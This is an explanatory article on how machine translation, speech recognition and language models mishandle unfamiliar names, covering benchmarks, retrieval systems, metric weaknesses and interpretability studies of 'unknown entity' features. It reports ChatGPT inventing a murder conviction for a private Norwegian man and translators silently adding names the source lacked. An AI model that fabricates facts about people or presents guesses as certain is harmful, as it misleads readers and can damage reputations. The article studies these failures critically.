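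All of these models are old now. The 2024 paper's M-ETA score of 25.3 is for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the 2025 score of 46.7 is for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a more careful prompt. In July 2026, SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard* still listed no 2026 model. One team on it had tested nine models from 2024 without lookup, on a subset of the languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest M-ETA at 48.3, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 39.7, GPT-4o at 39.5 and o1 at 37.5. The model with the highest COMET score, o1-mini, came sixth on M-ETA. The leading models of 2026 have probably learned many more titles, but we can't tell how many from the leaderboard.

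### Why a model may ignore the correct name

The ten best systems with access to the entity's identity all scored between 87.3 and 89.1, and the organisers give two reasons why they did not get closer to 100. When an established equivalent looks nothing like the English title, a model sometimes uses a literal translation instead. In other cases, the model uses the established name but fails to fit it into the grammar of the sentence.

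The rejection is understandable, since most translations in the model's training data resemble their sources in meaning. Suppose the prompt gives *Inverso*, which means "inverse", as the Italian title of *The Peripheral*. If the model has not learned that title, nothing in the sentence shows that the two belong together.

Many languages change a name's form to fit the sentence, which makes the name harder to match. In Italian, "the plot of *Il giovane Holden*" can become *la trama del Giovane Holden*, where the article merges with the preposition. A program searching for the full title will miss this unless the translators also listed the shortened form. XC-Translate's translators had to give at least one form adapted to the sentence, but a database normally stores only the dictionary form.

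Wikidata probably explains more of the gap among the best systems than either of these reasons. Shi and colleagues found that Wikidata agreed with the human translators' lists on only 88.1% of the names in the test set. A program that inserted the Wikidata name every time would therefore score about 88, roughly what the best systems scored. The German Wikidata entry for the album *Dark Night of the Soul* repeated the English title. The competition data gave an "Andalusian Mosque" the number of a different entry from the one the team considered correct. But some weaker systems that also had the entity's identity scored only 78 to 80, so they must have lost or altered many names that Wikidata had right.

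A model can also fail to use a name it has learned. On French practice questions, GPT-4o scored 44.1 on M-ETA with the organisers' standard prompt and 56.1 with one that emphasised the name more. Neither prompt contained the French title, so the extra correct titles must have come from the model's memory. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that the models they tested had stored many facts they did not recall when asked. Adding names from BabelNet, another multilingual database, raised GPT-4o's score to 69.1, and presenting them as suggestions the model could reject raised it slightly more, to 70.4. With Wikidata names, also presented as suggestions, the score reached 88.5.

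### Looking names up with KG-MT

The 2024 paper also describes a translation system, KG-MT, that finds the entity without being told its identity. "KG" stands for knowledge graph, a database such as Wikidata that stores entities and the relations between them. The system adds lookup to a small translation model in three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for each entity's name and short description, then picks the entities whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, up to three of them.
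2. **Adding name pairs.** The system appends the names of these entities in both languages to the question, for example "The Catcher in the Rye → Il giovane Holden". The translation model has practised on questions in this format, so it can copy the Italian title from its own input.
3. **Fusing embeddings.** The system also places the entities' embeddings next to the translation model's internal representation of the question. The part of the model that writes the translation can then draw on information about each entity as well as its name.

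The measure of similarity in the first step is the cosine between the two embeddings:

s(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ × ‖t‖)

Here e is the entity's embedding and t is the question's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A score near 1 means the two embeddings point in almost the same direction.

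Adding name pairs and fusing embeddings each improved translations, and using both worked best. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the translation model NLLB-200, lookup raised M-ETA from 17.9 to 41.1, compared with 25.3 for GPT-4 at the time. Conia and colleagues could train their system on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Lookup helped much more in Thai, where the score rose from 1.8 to 39.6, than in Chinese, where it rose from 3.1 to 10.6. On ordinary translation tests, the system did slightly better than NLLB-200 alone.

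The correct entity came first for 85.9% of the questions and was among the top three for 92.1%, so retrieval was not the main obstacle. Yet M-ETA was only 41.1, which means the model often received the right Italian or Thai title and wrote something else. Replacing the retrieved entities with the correct ones raised M-ETA by only 11.6%. This is better evidence that models fail to use a correct name than the competition results, where the best systems were already close to the limit set by Wikidata. But KG-MT's translation models were small, and GPT-4o used supplied names much more reliably a year later.

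Lookup also avoids the need to retrain the model when a new film comes out. An editor can add the foreign title to the database, and the system can use it straight away.

### Missing names and namesakes

If the database has no entry for a name, KG-MT's translation model can use only what it learned in training. Working that way, NLLB-200 got 17.9% of the names in the XC-Translate benchmark right. XC-Translate can't measure how a system handles a missing title, because it includes only entities that have a name in the target language. A gap can also be hard to detect. If a database's German field for an album contains *Dark Night of the Soul*, a program can't determine whether the album went by its English title in Germany or an editor copied that title into an empty field.

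Retrieving a namesake can be worse than finding nothing. Suppose a novel and an unrelated film share an English title, but only the film has a different title in Italy. A program that searches only for the English title may give the novel the film's Italian title. This is a silent substitution even though the title came from a database, because the reader sees a genuine title and no sign that it belongs to another work.

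KG-MT reduces the risk by including each entity's description in its embedding. During training, the retriever had to pick the right entity over others with the same name, so it learned to use the rest of the question. This training raised by 5.6% the share of questions for which the right entity ranked first. A question such as "Who wrote it?" points to a book rather than a film, but "When did it come out?" fits both, so no retriever can tell from the sentence alone which is meant.

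Letting a language model choose from a list of candidates does not necessarily solve the problem. Shi and colleagues built a chain of GPT-4o steps in which one step picked a name from BabelNet's candidates, another translated the sentence, and a third checked the result. The chain did worse than a single prompt that contained a BabelNet name. Sometimes a step copied the English name or answered the question instead of translating it, and later steps passed the error on. The program that collected candidates also missed names in lower case because it relied on capital letters.

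More recent models may be better at judging what they retrieve. *Think Before You Link* (September 2026) tested how well models identify rare entities from a passage and an image, with the help of English Wikipedia. It found that keyword search made ordinary chat models worse at this but helped models that reason before they answer, and that search by embedding worked better than search by keyword. The task was identification, not translation, but a translator has to do the same thing to choose between two works with the same title.

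Researchers are also studying when models should use lookup. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train translation models to retrieve information only when it helps. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of training to help a model make better use of what it has already learned about names in other cultures.

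### The limits of the benchmark

XC-Translate tests names that differ across languages more than it tests obscure ones. It treats an entity with names in five European languages as relatively well known, so a private person called Zhang Wei would not qualify, nor would a minor novel that nobody has translated. A low M-ETA score therefore shows that a model fails to produce established equivalents, but it is weak evidence about how the model treats names in general.

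The questions are also simpler than most real documents. They test translation only from English into other languages, and each is about a single entity. A newspaper article may mention a film five times, shorten its title and discuss its director in between.

A further difficulty is that Wikidata supplied the candidates for the benchmark, the suggestions that the human translators saw, and the names that most of the best systems looked up. Part of Wikidata's advantage over BabelNet may come from this overlap rather than from better names, although the translators checked and corrected the suggestions. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) examines loops in which one database supplies both a system's names and the answers used to score it.

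The same paper describes an older weakness of scores that only check whether a name is present. A 2021 study showed that such a score doesn't catch a system that appends the required term to the end of its output. M-ETA has the same weakness. A model could print both *La periferica* and *Inverso* instead of choosing one and get full marks, even though the Italian sentence would be confusing.

M-ETA gives no credit for admitting doubt. A model that keeps the English title and adds "Italian title not found" scores 0 unless the English form is on the list. A model that confidently writes *La periferica* also scores 0. The first answer is far more useful because the reader knows what to check, but a developer training for a high M-ETA will do better if the model always guesses.

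Human annotators can follow a more sensible rule. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models turn database entries about rare and well-known entities into sentences in English, Italian and Spanish. The annotators who wrote the reference answers had to use a name's established equivalent if one existed. If they could not find one, they left the name untranslated and flagged the entry as a problem in a separate column.

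For judging machine translations of these sentences, the guidelines count a name as correct only if people commonly use that form in the target language:

- "Christ the Redeemer" is correct for the statue that is *Cristo Redentore* in Italian, because English speakers call it that.
- "Wolfy Albert" is wrong for the Italian comic *Lupo Alberto*, even though *lupo* means "wolf".
- "Luigi il Precursore" ("Louis the Forerunner") is wrong for the medieval count Louis the Springer.

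This rule depends on usage, not on the words in the name, so an annotator may have to look up each case. An automatic correction tool in the same project applied the rule inconsistently. Given the translation "Wolf Albert", it recommended "Wolfy Albert" in its explanation, then stated a few lines later that the proper name was "Lupo Alberto".

### Quality scores and swapped names

Most automatic quality scores compare a system's translation with a human one, called the reference, which may itself contain errors. In three sets of expert annotations from 2022 to 2024, wrong names made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors in human references. A system that gets such a name right may lose points because its output differs from the reference.

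Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested eight quality scores on this problem, with translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. The results cover only the five scores that use a reference. The researchers kept the system's translation fixed and changed names in the reference, for example replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. They then counted how often the translation scored higher against the altered reference than against the original, which should almost never happen with a reliable score.

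| Quality score | What it compares | Score rose after a name swap |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | sequences of characters | 98% of segments |
| BERTScore | embeddings of words | 95% |
| UniTE | whole sentences, using a trained rating model | 65% |
| xCOMET-XXL | whole sentences, using a trained rating model | 27% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | whole sentences, using a trained rating model | 23% |

The claim in the paper's summary that no metric detects swapped names is too strong for xCOMET and MetricX. On average, both correctly gave lower scores after a swap, and their scores rose in only about a quarter of cases. They did worse on the segments with the fewest swapped names, where scores rose in 38% of cases for xCOMET and 30% for MetricX. This matters in practice because 87% of the real references with a wrong name had exactly one.

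The chrF score rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is puzzling because changing a name in the reference should normally make it less similar to a translation that has the right name. One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. Besides inserting the name Weber, the alteration reworded a German sentence about a battery from *habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden* ("I have a running time of about 4 hours") to *hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden* ("it lasts roughly 4 hours"). If many references were reworded this much, they may resemble the system's translation more closely for reasons unrelated to names. The same problem could affect the other scores.

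Name swaps also changed how the scores ranked nine translation systems. The swaps reversed the order of six to eight of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, depending on the language, and of one to three under xCOMET and MetricX. A company choosing between two similar systems could pick the worse one because of errors in the references.

REBEAL does not directly measure whether a score reflects a wrong name in a system's own output, and it did not test the version of COMET used at SemEval. The competition results are better evidence because they compare COMET with a human list of names for the same translations. Anyone evaluating a translation system for documents full of names should check the names separately.

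Kim and colleagues also gave the altered references to a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B, and told it to rely mainly on the English source. Swapped names had very little effect on its translations, while other kinds of damage to the reference changed them considerably. The rewording in the data makes this result uncertain too. If it holds, it suggests that a model can reject a wrong name in its prompt by checking it against the source. That would protect against some bad lookups, but a model that rejects names because they look nothing like those in the source will also reject correct names such as *Il giovane Holden*.

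## What models produce when they guess

A guess is a choice made without adequate grounds, so it can still be right. Suppose a model is translating into Arabic an English article about a man called Hamid, whose name could be spelled حميد or حامد. If the model picks a spelling because it is more common, it is guessing, even though it will often be correct. If the article shows that the man is Hamid Karzai, the former president of Afghanistan, the model has good grounds for choosing حامد, so the choice is an inference.

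Readers also need to know when part of a translation is inferred. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives an example where they aren't told. In an English sentence that didn't name the country, a speaker warned about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation inserted "North Korea's". The inference is plausible, but a Dutch reader will think that the speaker named North Korea, which could be politically sensitive. Writing "its [presumably North Korea's]" would give the reader the same help and a chance to disagree.

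### Facebook and Xi Jinping's name

In January 2020 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader, posted a statement in Burmese about the visit on her official Facebook page. Facebook's automatic English translation repeatedly rendered his name as "Mr Shithole". It also translated a headline from the Irrawaddy, a local news journal, as "Dinner honours president shithole".

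Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, according to a Reuters report in DispatchLIVE, *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation*. The company said its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and guessed at the translation. Similar Burmese words starting with "xi" and "shi" produced the same obscenity when the company tested them, so the fault was not specific to Xi's name. Google's translator did not make the error.

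Language Log's *President Shithole* quotes a reconstruction by Julian Wheatley, a linguist who works on Burmese. The three syllables of Xi's name in Burmese sound much like three Burmese words meaning "shit", "excrement" and "anus". Wheatley suggested that the system, lacking the name, chose the nearest-sounding phrase that made some sense, though he thought this explanation "a bit far-fetched". Facebook's account doesn't describe the steps.

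Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020) reports that Facebook temporarily switched off Burmese–English translation. It had done the same in 2018, after Reuters found that the tool was producing bizarre results. In one case, far more dangerous than an insult to a president, the tool translated a post that advocated killing Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

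The error over Xi's name was easy to notice. The Times of Israel's *Sh\*t happens* quotes a translated announcement that "Mr. Shithole, President of China" would arrive at 4 p.m., so English readers could work out who was meant. If the system had chosen another Chinese politician's name, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

### Fluent errors in early neural translation

Neural translation systems were prone to guessing from the start. The statistical systems they replaced assembled translations from stored phrases, and their output on unfamiliar material was often visibly broken. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an early comparison that found neural systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", especially on types of text they had not been trained on.

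*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports human ratings of translations of unfamiliar types of text. The raters judged 84% of the neural translations inadequate, compared with 57% of the statistical ones. 35% of the neural translations were both inadequate and fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical ones, and someone who read only the output had no way to spot these fluent errors.

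Researchers then provoked such failures on purpose. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes the usual method:

1. Translate a sentence.
2. Damage the sentence slightly, by deleting letters at random, capitalising some words or inserting a random token at the beginning.
3. Translate the damaged version, and count it as a hallucination if the result is very different from the first translation.

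*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a test on 200 sentences that a system had translated well. Inserting the "unknown" symbol at various positions sharply reduced translation quality, and inserting a common word did less damage. A single unfamiliar name could therefore be mistranslated and also spoil the rest of the sentence.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) linked these failures to a theory about how models memorise rare training examples. They traced hallucinations on undamaged sentences to particular patterns of noise in the training data. Such errors can multiply when developers train one system on another's output.

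### Hallucination in translation by language models

Current language models have no "unknown" symbol to output in place of an unfamiliar name. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, found hallucination rates near zero on earlier benchmarks, so they looked for harder sentences. They had four commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other models checked the 16 million outputs, and linguists reviewed those flagged by at least two of the three.

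This left 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 outputs. The true rate may be higher, because the linguists saw only the outputs that the models had flagged. When Wu and colleagues ran 17 models on the sentences behind these errors, the models hallucinated on 33% to 84% of them. Those rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to everyday translation, because the test included only sentences that had already caused a hallucination.

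Many of the errors were translations in the wrong language. Others added information, including names, that the source didn't contain. For example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Names on forms and labels are often shorter than 50 characters. Texts of that length give a model very little context, and they had the highest error rate, at about 0.24%.

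It is less clear how many of these errors begin with an unfamiliar name. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), 2,178 English sentences caused hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in each of the other four target languages. If strange words in the source were the main cause, many more of the same sentences should have caused hallucinations across languages. The hallucinations seem to depend on the combination of sentence and target language, as would happen if a model had learned a name's accepted form in German but not in Chinese.

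Small additions are the hardest to catch. Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, tried a program that matches words in a translation to words in the source and flags those left unmatched. To limit false alarms, it flags only runs of at least two or three unmatched words, so it misses a single invented word. It would probably miss a swapped name too, because it could match the wrong name in the translation to the right one in the source.

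Leading models of late 2026 are stronger than the ones in these studies, but the problem remains. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe hallucination as a critical obstacle to using machine translation. To help others build detectors, they had professional translators mark hallucinated passages in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs.

### Under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training text, cause odd errors. The best-known such token in GPT-2 and GPT-3 was SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit user name. When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, they sometimes got an unrelated word such as "distribute". *AnomaLLMy* (2024), which looks for such tokens by checking where a model's predictions are unusually uncertain, cites Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins's February 2023 report on the phenomenon.

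The list of numbers that represents a token starts out random, and training adjusts it when the token appears in the text. If the token hardly ever appears, its numbers stay close to meaningless, and the rest of the model is barely trained to use them. *Fishing for Magikarp* found tokens like this in a wide range of models.

An ordinary unfamiliar name doesn't have this problem, because its pieces are common in other words. Under-trained tokens therefore explain a few striking failures, but probably very few of the wrong names in translations. Developers can also search a vocabulary for these tokens before releasing a model, which they can't do for every rare name.

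### Replacing a rare name with a common word

Silent substitution is easiest to understand in spelling correction, where the arithmetic is simple. A traditional spelling corrector considers each word that the writer might have intended and estimates:

P(intended | typed) ∝ P(typed | intended) × P(intended)

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who means the intended word would type these letters, and the second is how likely that word is in this context. Suppose a writer types "Beatty", and the corrector is set to expect that people type a word correctly 99.5% of the time and type "Beatty" for "Beauty" 0.1% of the time. It will change the name if its estimated probability for "Beauty" in that position is more than 995 times that for "Beatty" (0.995 / 0.001 = 995), which can easily happen with a rare surname.

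*Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) reports this error in Wikipedia articles, along with "Riddle" changed to "Middle". Names tend to recur within an article, so the program often made the same wrong correction repeatedly. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023), a study of Icelandic, reports that models working with subwords sometimes made a similar error, changing a misspelt place name into the name of a different place.

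Autocorrect on phones may replace a name with a word that isn't a name. I Am Not A Typo, a British campaign against such corrections, told a news agency that autocorrect changes the names of two of its collaborators, Dhruti and Rashmi, to "Dorito" and "Sashimi" (The Star, *'I Am Not A Typo'*, 2024).

Speech recognition involves the same trade-off between input and expectation, but the input is sound instead of letters. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), many of the wrong words sounded like the right ones and made sense in context. Even the best transcript had two wrong place names, which a proofreader without the recording would have little reason to question.

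*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often speech recognition models get street names wrong. The researchers asked 78 people to record the sentence "I'm on …" with each of 29 San Francisco boulevards, such as Arguello and Cesar Chavez, and ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got the street wrong 44% of the time, even though any spelling that sounded right counted as correct. OpenAI's largest Whisper model got 14% of all words wrong but 27% of the street names.

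Names in everyday messages are much easier to transcribe. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 13 dictation systems on English messages with names such as Maria and the app Notion. All of them got names wrong more often than other words, but the largest gap was 9.7 percentage points. Only that gap remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. In quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap. The names were probably more familiar than Arguello, and full messages give a system more context than "I'm on".

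Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in that test, so even the largest gap added 0.2 points to the system's overall error rate. A buyer who compares products by that rate will learn almost nothing about how well they handle names.

Language models can also put a real name on the wrong person. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a model and a research assistant each tried to name the speakers at council meetings. Both gave a name for 960 speakers, and in 125 cases the two names were completely different. The researchers attribute such errors more to attaching names to the wrong stretch of speech than to fabrication, but either would mislead a reader of the minutes equally. The model also named 128 speakers whom the assistant could not identify, and the researchers treat these names as potential hallucinations.

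### Unequal error rates

These errors affect some speakers more than others. In the San Francisco test, accuracy was 64% for people whose primary language was English and 46% for those the researchers class as non-English primary speakers. When the researchers mapped one model's transcriptions, the locations were on average 1.26 miles' drive from the intended street for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second.

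All participants read the same 29 names aloud, so this gap comes from how people speak, not from the names' origins. The models had too little training on the voices of non-English primary speakers. Training them on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings with varied pronunciations improved accuracy for these speakers by nearly 60% relative to the original models.

The origin of the name probably matters as well, but the evidence is thinner. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) reports that speech translation systems got only about 40% of people's names right. In systems that transcribe before translating, most errors arose in transcription. The paper suggests three causes: how rare the name is in the training data, the nationality of the person named, and the nationality of the speaker. These are hard to separate because foreign names are usually also rare.

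I Am Not A Typo ran 13,532 names given to children in England and Wales through Microsoft's British English spelling dictionary, which marked 5,492 of them (41%) as errors. Cambrian News' *Correct autocorrect Microsoft adds Welsh names to dictionaries thanks to campaign* reports that the dictionary rejected Esmae, the name of 2,328 girls born from 2017 to 2021, but accepted Nigel, which parents chose 36 times in the same period. In Northern Ireland, the dictionary rejected 42% of names, and The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024) reports that the popular names among those rejected were often Irish in origin.

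The campaign's percentages count each distinct name once, however many children have it, so they overstate the share of children affected. The dictionary rejected only seven of the 100 most common girls' names in Wales. The figures for Northern Ireland are almost identical to those for England and Wales, so they don't by themselves show a penalty for Irish names. The dictionary only underlines a rejected name in red, which is annoying but doesn't change the name. Microsoft has since added hundreds of Welsh, Irish, African, Asian and other names.

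### An invented murder conviction

Inventing facts about a person can ruin their reputation, which is more serious than a misspelling that may send a taxi to the wrong street. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

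None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him. But he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the complaint describes the age gap in the story as eerily close to the real one. The Decoder, a news site, called it unclear how the story came about. Some of the matches could be chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Either way, an acquaintance who recognised the true details would have more reason to believe the rest. Holmen said this possibility scared him most.

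The complaint, dated 20 March 2025, argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European data protection law. It asks Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model and stop processing Holmen's data in the meantime. It also suggests a fine. Holmen had already contacted OpenAI himself and received a standard reply.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false information may still be in the model. It reports that in an earlier case, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts.

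noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending about ten months after the filing. The Irish data protection authority had taken over as lead regulator by the end of June 2025. noyb had tried to avoid this by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real say over the model.

### When guessing is reasonable

There is a serious case for letting models guess, since context often contains enough information to identify what a name refers to. If the model labels its answer as uncertain, the reader also has a specific suggestion to check, which is better than a blank.

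A model's background knowledge can make it more accurate than a careful human. *Beyond WER* (2026) compared transcripts of accented English by professional annotators with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the two disagreed, the researchers found the model closer to what the speakers meant, particularly for local foods, bands and cultural references that the annotators didn't know. They then used the model's transcripts as their answer key, with human checks on 750 recordings. An annotator who wrote only what was certain would have left many of those names blank. This is evidence for informed inference rather than for guessing in general, because a model that recognises a local dish from its sound and context has grounds for its answer.

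Context helps much less when it only reveals what kind of name to expect. Zhou and colleagues told some of their models that the user was about to give an address. The models became more likely to write a street name, but where they had failed before, the name was usually still wrong, and accuracy barely changed. Even when the researchers gave the models the full list of 29 streets, average accuracy was only 76%.

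This explains why the Facebook error looks avoidable. "President of China" describes only one person at a time, so a system that used the phrase could have inferred the name. "I'm on" could come before any street name in the city, and a confirmation code has no context at all. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of software that handles phone calls, notes that a caller who hears a wrong code cannot detect the error from context. Across the systems that transcribe speech before acting on it, accuracy on names, codes and similar items correlated at 0.93 with success at the caller's task.

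Some wrong guesses are noticeable. One model in the San Francisco test transcribed "Font" as "Bont", and a dispatcher who can't find Bont on a map will ask again. In the map experiment, 9% of the transcriptions led to no location. A guess that matches another real street is worse, because the taxi will go to the wrong place.

A label makes a guess safer only if the label is specific. OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes appears with both correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. "Xi Jinping (name inferred from 'President of China')" shows which part is uncertain and the evidence for it. However, no label would have made the answer about Holmen safe, because "possibly a convicted murderer" would still have been damaging and there was no evidence for a reader to check.

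## How a model detects a name it does not know

A model that registered a name as unfamiliar before it began to answer could avoid some confident errors, such as the murder conviction that ChatGPT invented for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Several models have internal signals that a name is unfamiliar. In experiments, strengthening or removing these signals has changed whether a model answers a question or declines it.

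### Sparse autoencoders and steering

The list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token is hard to interpret, because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few ingredients from a large stock:

list ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as the original, and b is a constant list. Each a measures how strongly an ingredient is present at this token. Training penalises the network for using many ingredients at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. The texts in which an ingredient is active often share a theme, and researchers call the ingredient a feature.

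Steering tests whether a feature affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the list and let the model carry on:

new list = old list + α × d

For example, adding the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), multiplied by α = 5, to the list (3, 1, 4) gives (3, 4, 8). If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and random features don't have the same effect, the feature probably helps cause the behaviour.

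### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (November 2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

The researchers first tested which names each model knew. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata. They then prompted two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. The sorting is rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or know facts that weren't tested.

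They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature for unknown names gets this score:

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that was active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. For known names, the subtraction is reversed. To avoid features that worked only for, say, basketball players, the researchers ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

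The top "unknown" feature was active on three altered names: "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and, as a Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The top "known" feature was active on the real names. Most of the words in the altered titles are common, so the "unknown" feature can't simply detect rare tokens.

The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta:

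| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the "unknown" feature missed nearly half of the song titles. New songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases, which may explain some of the misses.

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation in ordinary web text between the features' activity and the probability the model had given each token. This matters because the end of a famous name is easier to predict than the end of an obscure one, so the features could have been tracking only how predictable each token is.

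One feature may not cover every kind of ignorance. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on questions that a passage either did or did not answer. They then tried the detectors on other material, including short texts about a famous actor (Gerard Butler) or an unknown one (Tania Scott), followed by a question about the actor's age. The detectors transferred inconsistently. The model had features that separated the famous names from the unknown ones, but they were different from the features found with the passages. The signals for a missing answer and an unfamiliar person therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

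### Steering a model into declining

The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma 2, which was trained only to continue text. The chat version was trained further, partly on examples of declining to answer a question for lack of information. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version on 100 questions about unknown names.

The unmodified 2-billion-parameter model declined some of the questions. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost all of them for every type of name. The same change also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so no component could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the chat training used a signal the base model already had.

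Strengthening the "known" feature instead had a much weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" feature did not reduce refusals at all.

Steering is also imprecise. The researchers had to add a list about twice as large as the one the model had produced itself. In one series of tests, they asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born and increased the steering strength (α) step by step. Without steering, the model guessed Berlin. At α = 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At α = 800, the "unknown" signal was so strong that it damaged the name itself, and the model began to talk about "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player.

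### Weaker attention to the name

When Gemma answers a question about a player, it first combines the pieces of the name at the name's last token. Attention heads in later layers then extract facts from that token and move them to the position where the model produces its answer. For Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". These heads retrieve facts about a name, unlike induction heads, which copy the name itself.

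The fact-fetching heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues showed that the "known" and "unknown" features help cause this difference. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the heads attend less even to a famous name, which presumably gave the model less access to the facts about it. Strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more to an unfamiliar name, even though there were few facts to retrieve, and this could plausibly lead the model to invent an answer.

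In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than random features did in 9 of 10 comparisons, and in Llama it did so in all 10. In Gemma 2 9B, the best-scoring "unknown" feature did so in only one comparison, but the second-best did so in 9. The mechanism is probably similar in all three models, but the best-scoring feature does not always have the largest effect.

### Declining as the default

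In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a different account of the same behaviour, based on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. When they removed the chat format and let the model complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball".

On their account, the chat model reaches its answer as follows:

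1. Any question in chat format activates features that promote declining.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which add to this effect.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" features. These suppress the first two groups, and the model answers "basketball".

The model therefore doesn't need to discover that it lacks information about Batkin. It declines unless recognition switches the default off.

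The researchers tested this by boosting the "known" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, whereas a single feature was enough in the smaller Gemma model. The interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

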